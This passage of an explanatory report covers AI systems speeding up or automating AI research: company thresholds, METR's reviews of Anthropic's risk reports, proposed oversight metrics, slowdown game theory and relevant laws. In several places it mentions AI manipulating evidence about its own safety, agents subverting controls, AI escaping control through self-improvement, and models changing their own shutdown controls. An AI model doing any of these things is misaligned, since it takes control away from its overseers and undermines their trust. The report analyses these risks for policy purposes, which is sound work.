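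In the July version, Anthropic also does not count AI as crossing the threshold if it does just enough research to keep progress steady as good ideas run out, since a steady pace gives little reason to expect acceleration. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, but it also means that a company could hand over much of its research to AI without crossing it.

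OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for models that can speed up AI research. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level. At the Critical level, it would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards were needed.

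The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets one capability level for AI that speeds up AI research and a higher one for AI that automates it. AI reaches the lower level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher level when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Google DeepMind recommends tighter security at the higher level, and it reviews the case for safety before large-scale internal use as well as before release.

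OpenAI's fivefold speedup is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, but OpenAI attaches a firmer promise to it.

### What Anthropic has to do now

Anthropic has already declared that its threshold has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which the company bases this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the pace of progress can double before any one model can replace the researchers.

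The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this point:

- It will fund ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour, by staff or by AI systems.
- It will test its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining how they work inside.
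- It will become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
- It will publish its progress and findings, subject to outside review.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a version of the fourth goal in October, for its safeguards against biological weapons.

Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry as a whole. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own. AI may come to produce much of the evidence about its own safety, so the developer should consider whether AI has manipulated that evidence.

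Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if other companies do not. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

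Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own. In the other, it has strong evidence that every such competitor has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The policy therefore does not require a delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is probably when a delay would matter most. Anthropic remains free to pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so.

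On November 30, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause keeps new models away from most outside users, but an unreleased model can still help build its successor.

It is also unclear whether the declaration triggers the policy's strictest rule on outside review. That rule requires Anthropic to get a full review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold. But the declaration is based on future models and the general pace, so the company could argue that no existing model is over the threshold.

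### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research twice this year. In May, it assessed a February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic's models scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for the tests to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticised the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR agreed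 with Anthropic because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

By the November review, the main issue was the possibility Anthropic had overlooked. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on July 15, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

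Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. But nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. In practice, the company has to judge for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and then act on that judgement.

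The evidence also comes late, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted on November 2 that it had not noticed one acceleration until afterwards. Acting on forecasts, as the company did a week later, avoids this delay, but outsiders cannot check the forecasts. Zinner notes that they were among the material Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment.

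### What outsiders would need to know

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a laboratory makes 200 decisions a week that need checking, and its staff check 180. If AI raises the number of decisions to 1,000 and better tools let the staff check 360, the number left unchecked rises from 20 to 640, even though the staff check twice as many as before.

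Automation could also narrow the gap. AI systems leave far more detailed records than people do, and a company can monitor them constantly, whereas human staff would not tolerate being watched that closely. If AI takes over routine work, researchers could spend the time saved on oversight, though their employer may prefer them to make the next model more capable.

No single number captures all this, so the paper proposes several kinds of measurement.

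| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | The number of researchers and how they spend their time, how the company divides its computing power, and how much of its research budget goes on equipment instead of people |
| Is safety research keeping up? | AI's test results, and the gains that staff report, for safety and capability research separately |
| Do people still oversee the work? | How far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what agents have permission to do, how often they subvert controls, and how well past checks worked |

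The measurements are more useful together. AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions may only mean it has become more reliable, but if the number of faults in its work also rises, the company has a problem.

Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers and the use of computing power from public sources, but they need the companies' help to get most other information. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry, so that companies do not have to reveal their methods to rivals.

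Even with good measurements, someone has to decide when ordinary research becomes recursive self-improvement. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, notes that people often reserve the term for a process that needs no human intervention. That definition is clear but not very practical, because a process could be dangerous well before people stop intervening in it. Conitzer asks about cases where AI does everything except buy its own hardware, or where people approve each step without really understanding it.

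The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started an $875,000 project on such questions. It points out that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In the project's first article, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which configurations of AI development call for stronger safeguards. This seems more promising than looking for one dividing line, since two laboratories could automate the same share of their work but differ greatly in what they allow their agents to change.

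### A slowdown that others can verify

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that companies and governments create a way to slow or pause frontier AI development together, to give alignment research and society time to catch up. The proposal gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and that each would need a credible way to show it had slowed down. It loosely modelled the idea on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

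AI research is harder to inspect than missiles, which inspectors can count, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Progress could continue under a limit on chips if AI kept finding more efficient ways to use them. To prove that it had slowed down, a company might have to show inspectors the methods it most wants to hide from competitors.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and that Elon Musk would never agree to one, let alone China. He also doubted that Anthropic's call for one was sincere. The call came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares, which is a reason to be suspicious of its motives but has no bearing on whether a slowdown would be a good idea.

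Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since put forward a more detailed plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarises its three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with access like that of employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

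Anthropic has begun the first step, which would help with verification because an evaluator who sees the daily work is harder to mislead than one who reads a report. The third step is awkward because it requires China to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to stay ahead of it, and China may not see why it should.

Amodei's November essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

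### Is it really a Prisoner's Dilemma?

People often explain the difficulty of slowing down as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Some people at the October meeting that included Conitzer's working group disputed this description, so Conitzer worked out when it fits.

In his game, two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, but each process also does expected damage *r* to both players. If the risks add up, two processes do 2*r* of expected damage. At the other extreme, the second process adds no risk, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do.

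The table gives the result for one of the players, whom we can call A. The other is B.

| Who starts? | Risks add up | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 | Risks don't add up, *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2*r* | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only A | 1 − *r* | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only B | −*r* | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever B does, so A should start if *r* is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if *r* is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is 1/4, both players start and both benefit. If *r* is 3/2, even a player who cares nothing about the other should hold back. Conitzer thinks most people at the meeting would have put *r* much higher than 3/2.

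When the risks don't add up and *r* is 3/2, A's best choice depends on B. A should hold back if B does, but if B starts, the damage will happen anyway, so A does better to start too and get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but if one neighbour is going to burn the house down, the other loses nothing more by lighting a candle too. He suggests that AI companies may have drifted into this position by habit, because racing ahead was much less dangerous when their models were weaker.

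Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. If the second process adds half as much risk as the first, the same reasoning gives a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when *r* is between 1 and 2.

In a Stag Hunt, each player wants to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable inspections might be enough to sustain a slowdown agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player would break the agreement even if certain that the other was keeping it, so there must also be a penalty. With *r* at 3/4, the penalty would have to be worth more than the 1/4 a player gains by starting.

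The game assumes that both players agree about the risk, but real players don't. Suppose A believes *r* is 1/4 and B believes it is 3/2. A will start. B will still hold back if the risks add together, but otherwise will start too, despite expecting a disaster. One optimist could therefore be enough to set off a race, and evidence that changed the optimist's mind could be as valuable as a treaty.

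### What the law requires

No law in force in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union limits how much AI research a company may hand over to AI. Existing laws mostly require companies to disclose and manage their risks, and GovAI notes that several of these laws drew on the companies' own frameworks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating AI that builds AI. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks. Covering internal use matters because the models that do the most to build their successors may never be released. But each company writes its own framework and can change it. Anthropic addresses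 SB 53 in a document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so the law does not necessarily bind it to that policy's thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law taking effect the same day will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society.

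At the federal level, the United States relies on promises from AI companies. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A release rule alone would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

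The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI is now improving twice as fast as it used to, it would advance as much in that time as it once did in three years.

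## Has this subject received less attention than other AI risks, and why?

AI companies now set thresholds for AI that builds AI, and lawmakers write bills about it, but most of this attention is recent. For decades, successor systems mainly interested philosophers, forecasters and a few AI researchers. Apart from weapons, the other things AI might invent still get little attention as a separate danger.

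No single figure measures how much attention this subject has received. Research agendas, lists of AI risks, company thresholds and news reports each capture part of it, and the results differ for successors, software tools and physical inventions.

### What researchers left out

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) discusses 29 directions for technical research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. In a short passage on risks it omits, the paper names "hazardous deliverables", dangerous technologies that advanced AI could help people develop. It compares these with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which people developed without AI.

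They say little about why they left out hazardous deliverables, although they accept that these could threaten the whole world. Their research directions do not explicitly address these technologies, whether or not AI helps to develop them, and they suggest that "related principles of safe and ethical oversight" could deal with the risk. They give clearer reasons for leaving out futures in which humanity survives but never flourishes. They wanted to avoid a debate about which futures count as bad enough, and they thought few readers would expect to find the subject under "existential" risk.

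The omission is good evidence that two researchers who saw the danger considered it other people's responsibility, but weaker evidence that invention got less attention than other AI risks. In 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, so nearly every such risk lacked technical work.

Five years later there was much more to summarise. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write that discussions of AI as an extinction risk generally focus on two pathways: accidents and misuse, and AI that adopts goals contrary to human interests. Invention appears in both only as a means. New pathogens are an example of what people could create by misusing AI, and recursive self-improvement is one step in an argument about how an AI with the wrong goals could escape control.

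This summary is a short preliminary to a paper about the critics of existential risk, not a full survey of the subject. But it draws on Bostrom, Russell and Carlsmith, who all discuss AI's ability to invent, though Russell gives successor systems only a few pages. People who condense the debate largely leave out their views on invention.

Other classifications of AI risk also leave out invention. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates sudden catastrophes from those that build up through many smaller disruptions. It lists seven categories of smaller risk, from manipulation to environmental and economic harm, and none is about invention.

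### How often lists of AI risks include invention

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing lists of AI risks into one database. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 categories. No category covers invention in general, but parts of the subject appear in at least four.

| Category | Share of documents | What it includes about invention |
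|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | Malware and weapons that people develop with AI |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | Self-improvement as a way for an AI to escape control |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% | AI work that competes with human creativity and invention |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | AI development and new weapons, among eight kinds of ability |

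Weapons do not lack attention. AI development is harder to judge, because a document counts towards the 26% if it discusses any of the eight abilities, such as deception or political strategy, so the share that discusses AI development under this heading could be much lower. When Slattery and colleagues describe the possibility of AI systems building dangerous new models, they cite only two of the 74 documents. These citations may be examples rather than a full count, but they suggest that the subject was not a standard item on such lists.

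About 62% of the risks in the database arise after developers release an AI system, and only 13% before. Lists that concentrate on released systems are likely to miss the risks of using unreleased models to build the next ones. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much focus on released systems may hide threats that arise during development.

Slattery and colleagues included only documents that classify many kinds of AI risk, so a long paper devoted to recursive self-improvement would not count. Their figures therefore show how often a danger appears in general lists, not how much research exists on it. Other subjects besides invention also have low figures. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in only 7% of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%.

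The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, has eight sections on risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and jobs. None is specifically about successor systems or invention. The report's summary of how AI might develop by 2030 mentions AI that speeds up AI research as one reason progress might accelerate dramatically, rather than as a separate risk. The report came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025, so it describes the debate just before successor systems became a leading subject.

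Software tools get the least separate attention of the three. In their account of security flaws, Slattery and colleagues mention outside tools that developers connect to an AI system, which may be unreliable or under an attacker's control, but not tools that the system writes for itself. Yet by February 2026, AI was helping to write most of the new public tool servers that Stein examined. Security researchers may catch many problems anyway, because a faulty or malicious program is dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote it.

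### Thresholds for weapons and for AI research

Company policies addressed successor systems earlier than most general lists of AI risks did. The *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a version that took effect in October 2024. That version required stricter safeguards for models that could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do research and development autonomously. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now also have thresholds for AI research.

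A threshold for invention in general would have to cover much more than AI research and the design of biological or nuclear weapons. Thresholds for those two abilities might not cover the design of a cheap surveillance device too small to see, even if the device gave one government enormous power over its citizens.

A threshold for AI research could cover part of this gap, because a system able to replace a company's AI researchers could probably do much other research too. But it might not cover a specialised system that was very good at chemistry and poor at programming. A company can also restrict one inventive skill without setting a general threshold, as Anthropic did when it kept protein design out of general access in Claude Fable 5. The abilities most likely to be left uncovered are therefore those with no obvious link to AI research or to any known weapon.

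Governments have also covered some inventions indirectly, through the broad category of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers must report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a risk to assess and reduce. These loss-of-control provisions would cover an AI that invented a way to escape its developers' control, but not a harmful product that stayed under its owner's control.

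### How successor systems became news in 2026

The idea of machines that design better machines has been public since Good's papers of the 1960s. In 2026, AI companies began to describe it as something they were close to doing.

In December 2025, an OpenAI blog post described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. The bigger change came in June 2026, when Anthropic published figures on how much of the company's work Claude was doing. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reported that the company also planned to discuss the subject with lawmakers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wanted them to hear about it before the term "recursive self-improvement" became common.

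By September the subject had reached the general press. *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, explained the term a week after several AI industry leaders called for slower development. Anthropic had just published its automation index, and OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks.

Politicians responded in the same month:

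- The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until researchers had made it safe. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, repeated this demand for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI.
- Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves it. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would also ban models that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls without human involvement.
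- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of AI doing the whole research process by the end of 2028. In Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, people in that future resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI.

The Center for American Progress, a large think tank, later asked Congress for a joint committee on the subject, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

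This probably had two main causes. First, companies published numbers, so outsiders could discuss a measured trend instead of a thought experiment. Second, there was a series of security incidents, most importantly the attack on Hugging Face in July by a large group of OpenAI's agents. The attack was not a case of AI building its successor, but Kokotajlo used it to warn about automated research. He argued that about a thousand agents had been able to do this, and that companies that automated their research would have groups hundreds of times larger.

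Former employees of the companies added to the alarm. Conitzer describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and, in a widely shared post, accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Meanwhile, new companies, including one called Recursive, were advertising self-improvement as their purpose.

It is harder to say how much each of these mattered. The order of events is consistent with political attention following the published figures, but Anthropic had deliberately sought that attention. Some critics suspect this was marketing. Conitzer thinks some scepticism is healthy but wonders whether any company would advertise by describing the damage its product could do.

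John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people had for years used one generation of AI models to write code for the next. The amount of the work that AI did was new, as was the prospect that it might soon do all of it.

The design of successor systems by AI was neglected for a long time but no longer is. Most of the attention goes to whether companies should start or limit this process, and much less goes to what very capable successors would then invent. The members of Conitzer's working group turned out to have very different ideas about what those inventions would lead to.

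### Which explanations fit?

There are at least seven plausible reasons why invention has received little separate attention. A good explanation should account for why it has received less than other AI risks. If a reason applies equally to misaligned AI, which has had a large literature since Bostrom's book, it can explain only why people were slow to discuss AI risk as a whole.

**The best-documented explanation is that people classify AI inventions under other risks.** In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. Swoboda and colleagues discuss this as misuse, and Slattery and colleagues put what appears to be the same case under weapons. Both choices are reasonable, but they make AI invention look like a smaller subject than it is. This explains why invention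 seldom has its own heading, but it does not show that people have studied its dangers too little.

**Unknown inventions are hard to test for.** A company can check whether a model helps people make a known pathogen, because experts know the steps, but it cannot write a test for a technology nobody has thought of. Successor systems attracted much more attention in 2026, once companies could measure AI's share of the work, which supports this explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that evidence about future abilities relies on models, laboratory studies and theory, whereas some present harms are well documented. The link between weak evidence and low attention is still an inference, because misaligned superintelligence was also impossible to test for when it became a leading concern.

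**Academics were wary of predictions.** Conitzer recalls first-hand that AI researchers had a bad reputation for promising too much, and that after periods of low funding known as "AI winters" they preferred rigorous results to speculation. At a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, a stranger opened a conversation with Conitzer by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen, which Conitzer found startlingly forward. This wariness helps to explain why universities said little about successor systems, but it is a weaker explanation for why invention received less attention than misalignment, which required just as much speculation.

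**Nanotechnology may have made the subject seem like science fiction.** Critch and Krueger say that science fiction first popularised the idea of existential risk from AI, and that sensational reports put some academics off. They are writing about AI risk generally. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's takeover stories feature self-copying molecular machines, which plausibly made AI invention seem an even less respectable subject, but this is conjecture.

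**The work is split between fields.** Designing proteins, laying out chips and writing software require different experts, and specialists in biosecurity may know little about how companies train language models. As a result, nobody is clearly responsible for inventions in general. Critch and Krueger's omission fits this explanation, as does their remark that existential safety involves too many people and interests for any one researcher to pursue easily. But one omission is weak evidence for a claim about whole fields, so this explanation too is largely conjecture.

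**Describing a danger may help someone create it.** Critch and Krueger warn that discussion of AI safety could suffer if researchers came to see sharing information as too risky, though they don't report that this had happened. Secrecy is also hard to document because researchers who decide not to publish usually leave no public record of it. Biological weapons raise the same problem but are widely discussed, so secrecy alone cannot explain the difference in attention.

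**The same ability brings large benefits.** When Anthropic introduces its safety policy, it names faster scientific discovery and better healthcare as benefits of AI before it discusses the risks. Computer scientists have long tended to stress the benefits of their work. Critch and Krueger quote a group of them who in 2018 compared this habit to doctors writing about treatments without ever mentioning side effects. The habit is well documented, but it also applies to every useful kind of AI. It would explain why AI invention in particular has been neglected only if people found its benefits unusually attractive, which is plausible but untested.

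The first two explanations are therefore the strongest. The others probably contributed, mostly by delaying serious discussion of advanced AI in general.

### Is less separate attention the right amount?

Someone could accept that this subject has received less attention and still think that this is not a problem. On this view, an invention causes a catastrophe only if a person misuses it, an AI uses it for its own aims, or an accident happens. If researchers can prevent misuse, align AI systems and test products properly, they will already have dealt with dangerous inventions. Critch and Krueger similarly suggest that related kinds of oversight could address hazardous deliverables.

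The argument is fairly strong for software tools. A developer who checks what an agent's code does and limits the agent's access gets much of the protection needed, whether or not the code is called an invention. The argument is also strong for known weapons, which already appear in most general lists of AI risks. New headings also add to the confusion. Slattery and colleagues built their database because so many overlapping lists were confusing people, and the average list covers only eight of their 24 categories.

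Successor systems are different because they affect how much time people have to deal with every other risk. A rule against helping terrorists, for example, does not slow a company whose models are improving twice as fast as before. Alignment research covers whether a successor has the right aims, but it does not settle how fast companies should build successors or who should be allowed to decide.

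Physical inventions are a mixed case. If an AI designed a refrigerant that turned out, like CFCs, to damage the atmosphere, the harm would count as an accident, because nobody misused the AI and its aims were not at fault. But Swoboda and colleagues illustrate accidents and misuse almost entirely with weapons, and safety tests for weapons would not catch this problem. Chemical regulators might, unless they were too busy with hundreds of other new substances.

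The best reason to study inventions together is that their harms can accumulate. Kasirzadeh argues that disruptions too small to threaten civilisation can weaken it until a further shock causes collapse. The argument is about social harms such as misinformation, but it would apply equally to a rapid series of inventions, each tolerable by itself. Specialists in chemicals, drones and medicine might each judge correctly that their own field could cope, but all miss that the same courts, regulators and emergency services had to cope with everything at once.

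Giving AI invention separate attention need not distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find a lack of evidence for key steps in the argument, often made by critics, that talk of existential risk has this effect. They point out that more investment could support work on both present and future problems. A regulator that learned to assess new products faster would be useful even if AI never invented anything catastrophic.
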